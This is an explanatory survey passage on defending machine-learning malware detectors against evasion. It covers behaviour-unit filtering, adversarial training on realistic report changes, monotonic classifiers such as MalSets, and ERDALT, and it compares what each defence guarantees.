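One harmless extra call can break up the sequences that an n-gram detector counts. Zhan, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *An Adversarial Robust Behavior Sequence Anomaly Detection Approach*, try to remove such insertions before classifying the trace. Their system first learns "behaviour units" from unaltered logs. These are groups of at least three related actions, such as *open, read, close*, that help separate malware from harmless software. In a new log, the system keeps only actions that belong to a complete unit, even if other actions come between them, so *open, check time, read, close* becomes *open, read, close*. A neural network then classifies what remains, using both the individual actions and the units.

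The researchers tested this on Android app logs, inserting harmless-looking actions at rates of up to 40%. Their detector's F1 score fell by at most 6%, while that of an older detector, DeepLog, fell from 0.987 to 0.753. Without the unit features, the same classifier did only 0.8% worse at the highest insertion rate, so most of the protection seems to come from the filtering.

Zhan and colleagues altered the logs instead of building working apps, and they assumed an attacker who can query the detector but doesn't know how it works. An attacker who knew the units might choose additions that the filter keeps, and the method does not guarantee protection against this.

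### Training on altered reports

Adversarial training adds altered malware to the training data, still labelled malicious, so that the detector learns to recognise it. If $A(x)$ is the set of reports that an attacker could produce from malware with report $x$, the aim is to find the detector settings $\phi$ that achieve

$$\min_{\phi}\ \mathbb{E}\left[\max_{x'\in A(x)} L\big(h_\phi(x'),y\big)\right].$$

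Here $h_\phi$ is the detector, $y$ is the correct label and $L$ measures the error. The inner part finds the alteration that causes the largest error, and the outer part adjusts the detector to reduce that error.

Choosing $A(x)$ is the difficult part. The standard method for images calculates alterations from the model's internal workings. For malware, this often gives feature values that no working program could have, so a detector trained on them learns to resist attacks that nobody can carry out.

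In *How to Train your Antivirus*, Tsingenopoulos, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2024) restricted the alterations to realistic ones. They studied a machine-learning model from a widely used commercial antivirus product. The model reads the summary of a CAPE sandbox report, which lists the files, registry keys, commands, Windows functions, markers and services that the program used. Each entry appears only once, so repeating an action does not change the summary.

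The researchers allowed three kinds of change or excluded them as follows:

- **Additions** are allowed everywhere, since a program can always do something extra.
- **Replacements** are allowed for everything except Windows functions, because replacing a function could break the program.
- **Removals** are never allowed, because they would require rewriting the program's source code.

A replacement also has to be consistent. If malware writes a file called *a.exe* and then runs it, any new name for the file has to appear in both the list of files and the list of commands.

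A reinforcement learning agent, a program that learns by trial and error, searched for permitted changes that made the model label a malicious report harmless. The agent got a reward when it succeeded. The researchers then added its altered reports to the training data, trained the model on the mixture and ran the agent again. They repeated this 15 times.

They altered reports rather than programs to save time. Each round involved between 50,000 and 200,000 changes, and checking a changed program means running it for 150 seconds. They estimated that the full procedure would take about seven years on their equipment if they altered programs, compared with 45 hours using reports. A company with many sandboxes could shorten this by testing programs in parallel, but altering reports would still take far less computation. An attacker can't use this shortcut, because only a working program can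 infect a computer.

The researchers tested the finished model by training a new agent against it, using malware set aside for this purpose. The table shows how often the agent succeeded. An average report has about 1,000 entries, so the limits on changes were generous.

| Training | Attack success, up to 1,000 changes | Attack success, up to 2,000 changes | Accuracy on unaltered reports |
|---|---|---|---|
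| Ordinary | 73.8% | 80.2% | 99.0% |
| Adversarial, standard method | 72.2% | 71.8% | 99.1% |
| Adversarial, realistic changes | 0.0% | 1.6% | 99.1% |

The unhardened model often failed after as few as 10 changes. The standard hardening method barely helped, while training on realistic changes stopped nearly every attack without reducing accuracy. The hardened model also relied less on files and more on registry keys and Windows functions. Its greater reliance on functions makes sense because they were the only entries the agent could not replace.

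Tsingenopoulos and colleagues prove that a detector resists a given set of changes with probability $p$ exactly when the best possible agent succeeds with probability $1-p$. A success rate of 1.6% would therefore mean 98.4% resistance only if their agent was the best possible. The experiment cannot establish that, so a better agent might succeed more often.

The tests also covered only one model and three malware families. The researchers chose these families because they show their malicious behaviour without an internet connection. Telling three families from harmless software is much easier than detecting malware in general, which may be why hardening did not reduce accuracy. The researchers checked the changes on working programs in only a few cases. They also warn that adversarial training can make a model more vulnerable to changes it was not trained on.

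### Scores that additions cannot lower

Another defence rules out, by design, attacks that add harmless behaviour to lower a program's score. Suppose a detector gives a program 5 points for reading the browser's saved passwords and 3 points for sending data to an unknown server, subtracts 1 point for each ordinary document it opens, and flags any program that scores 6 or more. A program that steals passwords and sends them to an unknown server scores 8 and is flagged. If it also opens three documents, its score drops to 5 and it passes.

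Now suppose the detector never subtracts points. The thief scores 8 however many documents it opens. A detector like this is monotonic, which means that adding something to a program can raise its score or leave it unchanged but never lower it. If $x$ and $x'$ are the features before and after the change, $f$ is the score and $\tau$ is the threshold, then

$$x\le x' \ \Longrightarrow\ f(x)\le f(x'),\qquad\text{so}\qquad f(x)\ge\tau\ \Longrightarrow\ f(x')\ge\tau.$$

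The guarantee covers any number of additions, even by an attacker who knows the detector completely. It depends on the features as well as the score, because an addition must not lower any feature. The network share in the earlier example does not qualify because it drops when the app makes more display calls. Incer and colleagues left out five of their 13 kinds of evidence because attackers could easily change them or they did not fit a monotonic model.

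The drawback is that no sign of legitimacy can lower a program's score. A password manager that sends saved passwords to its own server might also score 8, and the designer would have to either accept the false alarm or raise the threshold and miss malware with the same score. Incer and colleagues trained and tested their monotonic classifier on over a million programs. It detected 62% of malware at a 1% false-positive rate, about 13% less than an unrestricted classifier.

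*Monotonic models for real-time dynamic malware detection* (Chistyakov, Lobacheva and colleagues, 2018) applied the idea to execution logs from the sandbox of the security company Kaspersky, using 2.9 million logs for training and 1.2 million for testing. On complete logs, the ordinary model rated a random harmless program as more suspicious than a random malicious one about twice in a million comparisons. The monotonic versions were much less accurate, making this error between 6,200 and 12,600 times in a million.

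But a detector on an endpoint has to judge a program while it is still running. The ordinary model's score rose and fell during a run, so a harmless program could look malicious for a moment. When the researchers judged each program by its highest score during the run, the ordinary model did hardly better than chance on a sample of 1,000 logs. The monotonic models did exactly as well as they had on complete logs, because their scores never fall. In one ransomware log, the score crossed the threshold after about 350 events, early enough to save the files the program had not yet encrypted.

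Microsoft reported in 2019 that it had used monotonic models in its antivirus service since late 2018. They caught less malware overall than ordinary models, so the company ran both kinds together. One monotonic model protected an average of 200,000 devices a month from malware that nothing else had caught. Such a combination keeps the monotonic models' guarantee only if the ordinary models cannot override a monotonic model that flags a file.

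Hardening now reduces accuracy less than it used to, at least for static detectors. *More Is Never Less* (Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro, 2026) presents MalSets, an Android detector that turns each feature of an app, such as a permission, into a list of numbers and keeps the highest number in each position. For example, (0.9, 0.1) and (0.2, 0.4) give (0.9, 0.4). Adding a harmless feature with the numbers (0.3, 0.7) gives (0.9, 0.7), which leaves the 0.9 unchanged. If the detector averaged the numbers instead, the first would fall from 0.55 to 0.47, and enough harmless features could hide the malicious one. A final monotonic step turns the numbers into a score.

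Herzog and colleagues tested MalSets on Google Play apps from July 2022 to December 2024, using five attacks that add code from harmless apps. None of the attacks fooled MalSets, while the strongest succeeded at least 95.7% of the time against all but one of the ordinary detectors from earlier research. Making MalSets monotonic reduced its F1 score by 20.2%, from 0.481 to 0.384. Other monotonic detectors lost between 22.8% and 64.9% compared with their ordinary versions. Even without an attack, MalSets still scored higher than ten of the twelve earlier detectors.

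### Learning which edits to ignore

Some edits lower one feature while raising another. For example, a program may be able to create a file with either of two functions. If it calls the first five times and an attacker replaces three of those calls with calls to the second, the counts change from (5, 0) to (2, 3). A monotonic score based on the first count could fall, but one based on the total would not change, because the total is still 5.

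ERDALT, a static detector by Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz (2025), in *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design*, learns such combinations from examples of edited files. Its first layer, $L$, computes weighted sums of the features. Training pushes this layer towards weights for which no known edit lowers any of the sums. If an edit changes the features by $\delta$, this means $L(\delta)\ge 0$. A monotonic classifier then scores the sums. Because $L$ is linear, several edits in a row give

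$$L(x+\delta_1+\dots+\delta_n)=L(x)+L(\delta_1)+\dots+L(\delta_n)\ \ge\ L(x),$$

so the score cannot fall either.

The proof assumes a finite list of possible changes to the features, all available to the detector during training. In practice the detector learns from a sample of attacks, so Gimenez and colleagues call it only "empirically robust". They tested detectors by running eight attacks on 200 malicious Windows files that each detector had recognised. In the table, "correct ordering" is the chance that a random malicious file scores above a random harmless one. A random forest combines the votes of multiple decision trees.

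| Detector | Features | Correct ordering | Files that resisted every attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | Standard | 91.6% | 82.0% |
| Monotonic network | Standard | 87.4% | 71.5% |
| Monotonic network | 40 chosen by hand | 69.0% | 100% |
| ERDALT | Standard | 93.0% | 96.0% |
| ERDALT with adversarial training | Standard | 85.5% | 100% |
| Random forest | Standard, minus those that known edits lower | 95.2% | 100% |

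The results in the second row depended on the features used. The monotonic network was easier to fool than the ordinary one because the standard features include proportions that fall when an attacker adds content. With 40 features chosen to be hard to lower, a monotonic network resisted every attack but was much less accurate.

ERDALT improved on the ordinary network in both respects, but a random forest trained without the features that known edits had lowered did better still. That forest is not monotonic, so it has no guarantee, and although it resisted attacks on all 200 files, it could still fail on up to about 1.5% of such files. Even so, these results give little practical reason to prefer ERDALT. Gimenez and colleagues leave adapting it to dynamic analysis for future work.

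### What each defence covers

| Defence | Changes it addresses | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Ensembles and distillation | Altered features in general | None |
| Behaviour units | Inserted unrelated actions | None |
| Training on altered reports | Additions and consistent replacements | A probability, if the agent found the best attack |
| Monotonic detector | Any number of additions | Additions never turn a malicious verdict into a harmless one |
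| ERDALT | Edits like those in its training data | The same for all its edits, if training covered every possible one |
| Randomised smoothing | Any edit below a certain size | The verdict stays the same |

A monotonic detector does not protect against renaming. If one of its features is a particular file name, malware that uses a different name gets a lower score. Training on altered reports protects against renaming, so the two defences could complement each other. Neither protects against the removal of malicious actions, which Herzog and colleagues describe as an open problem.

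An attacker who removes an action normally loses whatever it would have achieved. Evasive malware avoids this loss by withholding the action only in the sandbox, where it would have gained nothing. A monotonic score doesn't help against this, because a trace with fewer actions can only score the same or lower. On a victim's computer, the malware has to act to achieve its goal, so a monotonic detector should be more useful there. Chistyakov and colleagues designed theirs for that setting but tested it only on sandbox logs.
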